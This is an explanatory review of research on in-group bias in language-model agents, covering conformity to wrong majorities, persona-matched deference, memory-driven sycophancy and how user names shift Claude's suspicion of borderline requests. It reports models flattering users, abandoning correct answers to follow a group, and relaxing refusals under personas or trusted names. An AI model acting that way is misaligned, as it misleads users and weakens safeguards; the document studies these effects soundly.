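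In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) tested whether shared politics or demonstrated skill matters more when agents choose whom to consult. They adapted an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which found that people sought advice on sorting shapes from those who shared their politics. An agent saw four sources express political views and sort sentences into two meaningless categories. Some sources agreed with the agent's politics 80% of the time and others 20%. Some sorted correctly 80% of the time and others 50%, which is no better than guessing. The agent then chose whose answer to see.

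When choosing between a like-minded guesser and an accurate source with opposing politics, the agents picked the guesser 72% of the time with GPT-3.5, 83% with Qwen 2.5 72B and 89% with Llama 3 70B. A prompt that encouraged them to think about accuracy lowered the rate to 65% for Qwen but barely changed it for Llama.

The agents may have chosen political allies over more accurate sources without noticing which sources were more accurate. Over 20 learning trials, a difference between 80% and 20% political agreement is much easier to spot than one between 80% and 50% accuracy. Choosing a source is also different from deferring to it. Agents became more confident only slightly more often after seeing a like-minded source's answer than after seeing an opponent's (26% against 23% of the time for GPT-3.5, and 9% against 5% for Qwen).

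Expertise probably explains part of the effect in *Truth or Tribe*, possibly a large part. An experiment could settle this by giving both peers the same occupation and varying only their politics or religion, or by using group labels that imply no expertise, as in experiments such as *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

### Following one's own side or discounting the other

A positive M can come from trusting the in-group more or the out-group less. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* with 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They removed the names and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, judge each post while playing people with a range of values. They showed each post to the model without an author, as a baseline, and under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it.

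The personas had no political label. The model placed each one on a left–right scale in a separate conversation, and the placement never appeared when it judged the posts. The table shows how far each name changed support for the same text, on a scale where rejection is −1 and support is +1:

| Persona | Sánchez (centre-left) | Feijóo (centre-right) | Abascal (radical right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
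| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

If Sánchez is the left's own leader and Feijóo the right's, M is (−0.047 − 0.049 + 0.116 + 0.129) / 2, or about 0.07. The effect is clear but small on a scale that spans 2 points. None of it comes from extra support for one's own side, because averaged over all topics, every name lowered support in every group, and a rival's name lowered it more. Economic posts were an exception, where Sánchez's name raised support among left personas by 0.04.

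Posts about corruption lost support whichever leader they named. Left personas penalised Sánchez by 0.338 and Feijóo by 0.329. The penalties were nearly equal, so left personas showed neither leniency towards the leader who shared their politics nor the black sheep effect, in which people judge members of their own group more harshly.

Many of the false attributions were implausible, such as a post written on behalf of the government but attributed to an opposition leader. Yeste and colleagues flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name. This could explain some of the general loss of support, but it explains M poorly, because an odd attribution should reduce support from left and right personas alike. Two bigger limitations are that the names belong to famous people whose reputations go beyond their party membership, and that the study used only one model.

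The experiment on race and gender had a different result. When neither agent had a persona, Gemini changed its position 38.3% of the time in the persuasion task. The rate was 46.0% when the agents shared a race and between about 30% and 34% when they did not, depending on what the published average includes. Gemini therefore conformed more within a race, and less between races, than it did without personas. In GPT-4o, most of the gap between same-race and different-race pairs came from lower conformity between races, while in DeepSeek-V3 almost all of it came from higher conformity within a race.

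Agents with the same persona persuaded each other more than agents without personas did in all six comparisons, which covered race and gender. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with sharing an identity, since most racial personas were more persuasive than no persona even to agents without one. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that models only defer less to agents with a different persona, or only defer more to agents with the same one.

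### Groups of like-minded agents

Agents that share an identity can also do worse as a group. In another experiment, Borah and colleagues had four agents discuss whether political news items were true. When all four were Democrats or all four were Republicans, they became less accurate after the discussion. Mixed groups ended up more accurate than single-party groups. With GPT-3.5, mixed groups reached 67% accuracy, compared with 60% for single-party groups. With Llama 3, mixed groups reached 54%, compared with 44% for Democrats and 38% for Republicans.

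Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, ran a similar test with pairs of agents that matched or differed in sex, age or whether they lived in the city or the country. The agents judged online rumours, read arguments for and against, tried to persuade each other and judged again. When models wrote the arguments, accuracy improved, but for four of the six groups it improved less in matching pairs. When people wrote them, accuracy fell, and for five of the six groups it fell further in matching pairs.

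Both papers describe this as an echo chamber, but it could arise without any deference to the in-group. Two agents with the same persona are likely to start with the same opinion and make the same mistakes, so they have less to correct in each other. Neither experiment tracked whether agents abandoned correct judgments more readily when contradicted by an agent that shared their identity, as a match effect would require.

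Another experiment in *Mind the (Belief) Gap* suggests that a shared opinion may matter more than a shared label. It recreates a 1966 study in which people met four strangers, two of their own race and two of another. One stranger of each race agreed with them on some issue. They then chose two of the four to have coffee or work with. GPT-3.5 agents chose the two who agreed with them, regardless of race, 93% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 agents did so about two-thirds of the time. Random choice would produce this result one time in six. People in the original study made this choice 20–40% of the time in one setting and about 60% of the time in the other.

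If models treat users the way they treat other agents, a Black persona would be more receptive to a White user who agreed with it than to a Black user who didn't. A chatbot that appears to favour its own group may then be responding mostly to the views it expects that group to hold.

### What carries over from peers to users

The persuasion task on race and gender is structured much like a conversation with a user. An agent with a persona takes a position, and another agent with a stated identity argues against it. The other agent's words reach the model as text in its prompt, just as a user's would. If the match effect comes from imitating how people write to members of their own group, it would probably persist when the speaker is labeled a user.

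The work on rank offers some support for this. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, a news report on the experiments with senior and junior roles, Dolan (2026) writes that tuning models on human preferences made almost no difference to these effects. They seem to arise earlier, when a model learns from human text. Dolan suggests that a chatbot's safeguards might therefore weaken if a user claimed to be a judge or a doctor, but notes that the experiments involved only simulated agents.

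A match effect could be harder to see with users than with peers, because training for approval may already make a model defer to users so often that a shared identity adds little. Qwen3-8B shows how this could happen even between agents. On five of the six question sets in the single-peer test, it adopted a wrong answer more than 70% of the time whoever gave it, and similar peers had an advantage of only 2 to 3 points. On the sixth, it adopted wrong answers about 30% of the time, and the advantage was 4.7 points. Newer models that are better at resisting users' mistakes could therefore show a larger match effect than older ones that rarely resist them.

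The agents' instructions also differ from a chatbot's. An agent in these experiments has to play its character and settle on an answer, and nobody is relying on it for help. A company that gives its chatbot a conservative persona normally also tells it to help customers, which might limit any favouritism. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

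The largest gap in the evidence is about candour, because none of these experiments measures how many flaws an agent mentions when it reviews a peer's work. They record only whether an agent adopts a position, chooses a source or supports a statement. The results give some reason to expect that a conservative chatbot would abandon a correct answer slightly more often when a conservative user objected, perhaps by a few percentage points. They give almost no indication of whether it would keep quiet about the weakness in that user's argument about school hours.

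A researcher could measure how well these results transfer to users by running the persuasion task twice with the same personas and arguments, describing the speaker as another agent in one version and as the user in the other. If M were about the same in both, the many experiments between agents would be useful evidence about users. If M disappeared in the user version while overall conformity rose, the likely reason would be deference to users.

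## Experiments with arbitrary groups and with AI and human labels

Labels such as race, party and occupation give a model clues about what a speaker knows or thinks, but an arbitrary label such as "Group Blue" does not. If a model assigned to Group Blue defers more to Blue speakers than to Green ones, stereotypes, expertise and politics can't explain the difference, so shared membership is the likely cause. Arbitrary groups are also easy to swap, so a fully crossed design takes little work to run.

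### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science exams and logic puzzles. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each model first answered a question alone. In a new conversation, it then saw the same question with scripted answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The researchers included only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and counted it as conforming if it switched to the other participants' option.

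A sentence in the system prompt assigned the model to a group. For the arbitrary groups, the sentence was "You have been assigned to Group Blue", followed by a statement that the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. In another version, the prompt identified the model as an AI and the others as AIs or humans. In a third, it identified the model as a member of its real model family, such as Llama, and some participants as GPT models. Each participant's answer had a group label beside it.

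When nobody had a group, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. With groups, the rates were:

| Groups | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

The least meaningful labels produced the largest gap. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 16.0 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perceived expertise is also unlikely to explain it. This result is therefore better evidence than *Truth or Tribe* that group membership alone has an effect, because in that paper a similar peer often seemed better qualified.

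The researchers also repeated the colour experiment with the models in Group Green, which gives all four rates needed to calculate M. With all trials pooled, models in Group Blue conformed to Blue majorities 14.1% of the time and to Green ones 3.4% of the time. Models in Group Green conformed to Green majorities 14.4% of the time and to Blue ones 2.9% of the time. M is therefore (14.1 + 14.4 − 3.4 − 2.9) / 2, or 11.1 points.

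The other two comparisons are not crossed. The out-group family was always GPT, and the researchers tested no GPT models, so a general distrust of GPT's answers could have produced the 9.5-point gap. Similarly, the researchers never told any model that it was human, because they wanted the models to keep their real identities rather than play a role.

About three-quarters of the gap between Blue and Green comes from following the out-group less. Compared with the baseline, conformity fell by 9.1 points with an out-group majority and rose by only 3.1 with an in-group one. The rise is also less certain (p = 0.036, uncorrected for multiple tests). If the same pattern held for users, an assigned identity would mainly make a chatbot defer less to outsiders, and only slightly more to its own group.

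Ignoring an out-group majority made the models more accurate here, but only because every majority was wrong and the models could already answer the questions correctly. The majority's answers were the same under either label, so the models were not checking the out-group's answers more carefully. The models had to reply with a single letter, and most of the gap between the labels disappeared when they could reason before answering.

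Llama-3.2-3B behaved differently from the other models. It conformed 40.8% of the time with no groups, compared with at most 16.9% for any other model, and every group label made it conform less, even when the majority shared its group. Without it, the in-group effect for colours increases from 3.1 to 3.8 points, and the effect for model families increases from 3.1 to 4.4 points and becomes statistically significant.

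This outlier shows a weakness in using a prompt without a label as the baseline. Adding any group label might itself make a model more or less suggestible. If labels in general lowered conformity by 3 points, group membership would account for a rise of about 6 points for the in-group and a fall of about 6 for the out-group. Comparing the two groups with each other avoids this problem because both prompts include a label.

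### A correct answer from the other group

In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the right answer freed most participants from the majority's influence. Conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether such an ally would help a model, and whether the ally's group mattered. One of the seven participants now gave the right answer. Averaged over the three kinds of groups, the models adopted the wrong answer at these rates:

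| | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Wrong majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When a member of the majority's own group gave the right answer, models followed the majority's wrong answer about as often as when nobody objected. When an out-group member gave the right answer, models followed their in-group's wrong answer more often than if nobody had objected. They followed an out-group's wrong answer even less often when an in-group member gave the right one.

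Part of the contrast with Asch is unrelated to groups, because adding an ally when nobody had a label left average conformity roughly unchanged, at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models generally stopped choosing the wrong answer only once the right one had about as many supporters.

An ally from the opposing group probably has an effect because it lets the model side with its own group. When the majority is unanimous, the model sees only one group's answer, but when a Green participant contradicts six Blue ones, it sees a different answer from each group. In the colour experiment, the models chose the wrong answer 22.5% of the time when Blue participants supported it and a Green one gave the right answer, but 2.2% of the time when the colours were reversed. This 20-point gap is much wider than the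 12-point gap without an ally. *Truth or Tribe* likewise found larger effects when similar and dissimilar peers offered competing answers.

A chatbot usually talks with one user at a time, but users do report other people's objections. Suppose a conservative user tells a chatbot with a conservative persona that a liberal colleague dismissed the school argument, correctly, because it rests on one school and one term. If the ally result applies here, mentioning the colleague's politics could make the chatbot defend the argument more than it would if the user had reported no objection. This is only a prediction, because the experiment included no users.

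### How the gap compares with the human one

The 12-point gap between Blue and Green is much smaller than the 50-point gap Abrams and colleagues found when people answered aloud, but larger than the roughly 7-point gap when people answered privately. A model's one-letter reply doesn't fit either case well, because the prompt presents other participants, as in a public setting, but none of them will react to the answer.

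The models also adopted wrong answers less often than people did, which limited how large the gap between in-group and out-group could be. In relative terms, people who answered aloud followed their in-group about seven times as often as the out-group, and the models did so about four times as often.

The groups in that experiment had real differences, so Montrey's research on people in random groups is a closer human parallel. According to PsyPost's *Even completely arbitrary group membership has a surprisingly strong influence* (2022), participants were more likely to copy members of their own group even when they had nothing in common with them, and those who rated their own group as less competent still preferred to copy it. Group membership can therefore influence whom people copy even when they don't think their group is better informed, and the results for Blue and Green suggest that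 the same is true of models.

### Could the models be acting out a famous experiment?

Models are trained on text about Asch's and Tajfel's experiments, so they may recognise an experiment and produce the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with three open-weight models. Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer to a line-judging task before the model answered. The system prompt described the task as either a routine group task or a replication of Asch's experiment.

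With the routine description, every model conformed less than 1% of the time. Naming the experiment made no real difference to two Llama models, but raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 0% to 83.3%. On a version with invented symbols in place of lines, its rate rose from 0% to 39.2%. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the right answer and then wrote that it was following the group. It apparently judged the lines correctly but acted as a participant in Asch's experiment is expected to.

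*LLMs Trust Their Own* didn't name Asch's experiment, but it told models that they were in a study and assigned some of them to colour groups. Bose did not test whether hints like these are enough to make a model act out Asch's result. If they are, some of the gap between Blue and Green would not appear in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The low overall rate of conformity suggests that this effect is not large, since a model acting out Asch's result should have conformed more than 13.3% of the time at baseline.

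Bose also asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, as Tajfel's schoolboys had divided money. The model refused between 10% and 24% of the time without a persona, depending on the version, but less than 5% of the time with an agreeable or disagreeable one. An assigned identity may make a model more willing to treat people according to their group, even when the identity has nothing to do with the groups. Bose tested only those two personas, each a single sentence, so it isn't clear whether other identities would have the same effect.

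### Dividing points and choosing whom to criticise

Dividing points is less like deference than conformity is, but it has been tested on recent models. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites an experiment from Messi Lee's *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), in which agents in arbitrary groups, who lost nothing by giving points, favoured their own group in a single division.

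Chen ran a similar task with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each agent had ten points to divide between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it had to give all of them away, and in the other it could keep some. The table shows how many points the group labels alone added to the in-group member's lead:

| Model | Giving is free | The agent can keep points |
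|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own group when it could not keep any points itself. Chen attributes this favouritism largely to that setup, because it shrank when giving meant keeping fewer points. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way also cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to 25%. But some of the drop in favouritism in the table occurred because agents that had not played together before kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model, and so had fewer left to divide unequally.

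The zeros at the bottom of the table are more relevant to current chatbots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 ignored the labels even when favouritism had no downside. The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* are smaller and older, so the 12-point gap may be much smaller in the newest models. However, a model that splits points evenly may still weigh answers unevenly, and Chen did not test conformity to wrong answers.

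Models that ignore a bare label can still learn favouritism from examples. Chen gave agents a scripted record of ten earlier rounds. When the record showed each group favouring itself, GPT-6 Astra gave the in-group member 5.6 points more than the out-group member, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 5.7 more. When the record showed the agent's own group favouring the out-group, all 18 models did the same. This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating Tajfel's result, because then they would have favoured the in-group in both cases.

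The agents copied the behaviour they had seen. A developer might therefore create a match effect by including sample conversations in which a conservative persona is gentle with conservatives and sharp with liberals, even if the model would ignore the word "conservative" on its own.

An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh their group membership. When an in-group member had been stingy towards the agent and an out-group member had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the out-group member, while the four smallest favoured the in-group member. In a long conversation, a capable model may similarly respond more to how a user has behaved than to the group the user mentioned at the start.

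Chen's results don't support the black sheep effect. After a member of either group cheated, o3 and most of the older and smaller models gave the in-group cheater between 1 and 4.3 points more than the out-group cheater. Making a weak argument is different from cheating, but this is some reason to expect such models to be lenient rather than harsher toward in-group users who argue weakly.

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, comes closer to measuring criticism. Lee assigned twenty agents to groups called Kappa and Tilon and paired them at random over 500 turns. At each turn, one agent could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip to the other, offer it an alliance, or do nothing of consequence. Lee ran the experiment with six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

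When the prompts hid the groups, the agents treated both alike. When the groups were visible, every model treated its in-group better, and the rates at which it directed particular actions at the two groups differed by 5 to 16 percentage points. The agents did not become more negative overall, so counting only how often they criticised would have missed the bias, which lay in whom they criticised or praised. However, they criticised as a move in a social game, not to assess anyone's work.

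### When the other party is human

Chatbots are often told that they are AI assistants, and their users are normally human. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested the effect of this difference using peers labelled as AI or human. AI majorities raised conformity from a baseline of 13.3% to 17.4%. With human majorities it was 11.8%, which was not reliably different from the baseline. Models therefore favoured other AIs but, unlike with Group Green, did not conform reliably less to humans.

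The same preference appeared when one human disagreed with six AIs and was right. The models followed the AIs 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when seven AIs all gave a wrong answer. This difference is barely statistically significant, but it would matter in settings such as code review, where a human might object to a change that several AI reviewers have approved.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* offers two explanations for why the penalty did not apply to human majorities. Training that rewards deference to people may override a tendency to give less weight to out-groups. Or models may treat unlabelled participants in a study as human, in which case the baseline would already measure how far models follow humans, and a human label would change nothing.

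If models do make this assumption, the baseline may already include the discount, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that humans were exempt from it. The 5.6-point gap between AI and human majorities doesn't depend on the baseline. It fits poorly with the idea that training has made models especially deferential to people, since such models should follow human majorities more than AI ones. But these humans were only other participants, and the same models might defer readily to a human user.

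An experiment with a different baseline supports the idea that models have learned to treat humans carefully. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points. Agents chose from 13 splits, which ranged from strongly favouring one recipient to strongly favouring the other. They favoured their own group when everyone was an AI, but this favouritism disappeared when they learned that the other group was entirely human.

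The assumption that unlabelled people are human can't explain this result, because Wang and colleagues compared these choices with choices where both recipients belonged to the same group. They attribute the change to a norm about humans that models learn in training. The norm seems to depend on believing that the other party is human, since they also report that the bias returned when agents were uncertain. But a model can give humans a fair share of points without trusting their answers, so we may learn little about deference from this norm.

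The AI–human boundary also can't make a chatbot treat two human users differently. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the conservative and the liberal who submit the school argument are both outsiders because both are human. The boundary could matter more when a developer gives the model a human character, such as a nurse named Maria, because human users would then belong to its in-group. Testing both Maria and an AI nurse with human and AI speakers would supply the missing half of the crossed design.

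### Copies of itself and AI-written prose

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a game in which each player repeatedly chose how many of ten points to put into a shared pot. The system prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or as the same model, by name.

The opponent's name changed how much the models cooperated, but not in a consistent direction. When the instructions told both players to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if its opponent was supposedly a copy of itself. When the instructions told both to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, both differences shrank to less than half a point. These results concern cooperation, where a player may expect a copy to make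 the same choice it does, and they give little reason to expect more or less deference.

Models may also favour AI-written text when nobody labels it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. In the preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the items included consumer products and academic papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the AI descriptions, so the finding may not apply to newer models' prose.

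Laurito and colleagues interpret the preference as possible discrimination against humans. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the descriptions never identified their authors, so the models may have been responding to the style rather than to AI authorship as such. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data by comparing each model's choices across texts by different models, and detected no extra preference for a model's own text. This comparison is close to M because it separates a preference for one's own text from a preference for text that every model likes. The result fits a shared taste in prose better than a preference for one's own text, although it doesn't rule out a broader preference for AI authors.

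Differences in prose style could still distort a test of the match effect. If conservative users polished the school argument with a chatbot and liberal users wrote it themselves, a model with a conservative persona might review the conservatives' version more kindly because of its style.

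## Evidence from real users' histories, profiles and names

People seldom tell a chatbot which groups they belong to. The model infers this from earlier chats, a stored profile, an email address or the way they write. Studies that use these cues reflect ordinary use better than a prompt such as "I'm a conservative" does, but none of them varies an identity assigned to the model, so they can't measure M. They do show how strongly models react to realistic information about a user, and some of these reactions look at first like favouritism towards the model's own side.

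### Two weeks of ordinary chats

Jain and colleagues used their 38 students' chat records to test personal advice. They took ten posts from the Reddit forum where readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student could plausibly have sent them. Five models answered each post with no information about the user, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile condensed from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

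| | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A profile contains less information than the history it came from, yet in three models it had a much larger effect. Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. The instruction may not fully explain the effect, however. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and also found more sycophancy with memory than with plain chat history. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts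 memories from a conversation.

Some of the effect of a long history was unrelated to the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' chats with machine-written conversations of the same length and no personal details, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, the real histories raised it by about the same amount. A researcher who gave in-group users a long history and out-group users a short one could mistake the effect of length for an effect of shared identity.

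The students' gender and politics made no significant difference to the advice. If an assistant with no persona treated liberals as its in-group, it should have given the 17 liberal students softer advice than the other 21. But the sample is too small to rule out such a difference, and politics has little bearing on everyday conflicts over food or travel.

In a second test, which did involve politics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy the American government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The history alone made no significant difference, but ratings rose with the accuracy of the model's guess about the student's politics. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one was associated with an increase of about 0.4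 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

How often a model recognises users' identities would also limit any match effect. If a model identified 45% of users correctly and favoured matched users by 10 points when it did, the average effect over all users would be at most 4.5 points. Recognition is easier when users volunteer opinions. The systems in Timoneda's audit inferred a political identity from a few remarks made in small talk, not just a view on the topic at hand.

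A fixed chat history also doesn't capture how people respond when a chatbot knows about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who asked chatbots for advice over five days and found that personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore receive different cues about them than one that doesn't.

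### A profile that fits the message

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had more control, because they took their users from an existing public collection of invented characters. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw undue agreement when it came from one particular persona, and sent them to 14 models. A one-paragraph profile before the message described that persona, described a different one or was missing. Some versions also included a long conversation of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The table shows how far each version changed the rate of inappropriate agreement:

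| What came before the message | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The right profile | +7.0 |
| The right profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.5 |
| The right profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about maths and science, no profile | −1.5 |

Giving the models someone else's profile made little difference, so having a profile to read was not enough to make them more agreeable. The profile had to fit the message, possibly because it then made the user seem more credible. For example, a mistaken claim about a drug may sound better informed if the user's profile mentions twenty years of nursing. The model would then be giving the user too much credit because of their apparent expertise rather than a shared identity.

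If the argument about school hours sounds more natural coming from a conservative parent than from a liberal student, models may be more lenient with the conservative under every persona. That advantage cancels out of M in a crossed experiment, but it would distort the results of an experiment with only one persona.

A conversation with one persona raised agreement even when a different persona wrote the message. Personal conversation seems to make models somewhat more agreeable in general. The maths and science conversation slightly lowered agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found that impersonal conversations raised it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

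The right profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. These figures may not reflect ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test because the profiles were complete and explicit, whereas a real chatbot's memory is often patchy.

### What human raters reward

The same paper tests an assumption behind the approval route, that models learn to agree with users because people prefer agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human judgments that developers can use for training. They then took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

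The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies in a pair were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared when the user was right.

The exceptions depended on who judged the replies. When a user made a false claim about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

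Developers also use language models as judges in training, and these judges can introduce an unintended preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small Llama model on such scores. On average, emphasising a value produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it.

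These results weaken the argument that approval training must hide any match effect by making models agree with everyone, because the pressure to agree looks modest and uneven, at least in these collections. The analysis didn't examine whether raters more readily forgave criticism from an assistant that shared their identity. If they did, approval training could itself create a match effect.

### Does a "social peer" share the user's identity?

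In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) report that personal information makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and less independent when it acts as a social peer. This would be nearly direct evidence for a match effect if being a peer meant belonging to the user's group.

They gave nine models tasks with and without an invented description of the user, covering traits such as age, education, job and personality. A judge model then compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, the personalised reply should have scored higher half the time. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

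| Task | Quality compared | Personalised reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice (adviser) | Accepts the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Personal advice (adviser) | Hedges | 70.0% |
| Judging a conflict (adviser) | Accepts the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Judging a conflict (adviser) | Hedges | 68.3% |
| Debate (peer) | Is open to the user's position | 70.4% |

Models given information about a user were more likely to question the user's view of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's side in debates.

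But "peer" here is a label for the kind of conversation, and neither prompt stated that the model and the user belonged to the same group. The debate prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, gave it a position and instructed it to debate the user. In the other task that Kelley and Riedl class as a peer setting, the prompt described the model as designed to help a client reach a long-term goal, while the client pressed for something easier, which sounds more like an adviser's role.

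The contrast between the roles is also less clear than it looks, because the measures differ. The judge was instructed to look for hedging, questions and acknowledgements when scoring openness. Hedging rose by about as much in personal advice, so models may have become more tentative in both roles. Kelley and Riedl did not measure whether the models accepted the user's framing in the debates, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

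A longer test of one model, Qwen3 235B, recorded whether it abandoned its position over ten rounds of objections. Giving the model its opponent's profile did not make it abandon its position more often, and may have made it keep that position slightly longer. When the opponent's arguments also drew on personal experience, the odds that the model abandoned its position were about 2.4 times as high as with generic objections. However, those arguments had different content, and a first-hand account can be a reason to change one's mind, so the result doesn't show that the model was deferring to the person.

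Two other findings bear on how a match effect might arise. Models were more open to users whose descriptions suggested they wanted validation, which supports the idea that models infer what users want. Very little information was also enough to change the debate replies. When Qwen3 235B had only one or two sentences about an opponent's age, gender, education, job and social class, its replies to an objection were more open than the generic ones 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% when it had a passage about Washington DC instead.

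To find out whether the model's role changes the effect of a shared identity, a researcher would have to vary both. The researcher could tell the model that it is a nurse or a teacher, then have it advise or debate users who are nurses or teachers, testing every combination.

### Names that models recognise

*User awareness in frontier models* (2026), by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, tested a more specific cue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can place the user's account email address in the model's context. The researchers changed that address and a short note giving the user's name and employer or job, but kept the tasks the same. They used 280 identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, people with ordinary names at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public.

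When a borderline request seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat it with suspicion than when it came from the general public, and 8.1 points more likely to provide what was requested. It was 14 points more likely to treat the request with suspicion when it seemed to come from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about language models. Zhong and colleagues stress that these reactions to a name in a prompt reveal nothing about either person.

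Other effects of Askell's name fit poorly with reading this as in-group favouritism, in which Claude trusts someone from the company that made it and distrusts a critic. Her name took 5.0 points off Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said it would. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, four of them made by other companies, her name lowered this kind of confidence in 22 models. It also lowered the grades that 21 or 22 of the models gave to an assistant's reply, depending on how the prompt presented the reply. The drops were statistically significant in 12 to 16 models, and no model showed a significant rise.

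GPT models reacted to Askell's name in the same direction as Claude, although she works for a competitor of their developer. This would not be expected if group membership explained the effect. A simpler explanation is that models associate her name with careful scrutiny of AI systems, so they become more cautious about their own abilities and more critical of an assistant's work.

The 24-model comparison doesn't settle the result about suspicion, however, because it left out borderline requests. The closest check is a run of the full list of names on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In that run, well-known people in AI met less suspicion as a group, but no individual stood out significantly. The special trust in Askell has therefore appeared only in her own company's model, which could support the in-group reading. But the GLM run also used a simpler setup than Claude Code,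 which could explain the difference.

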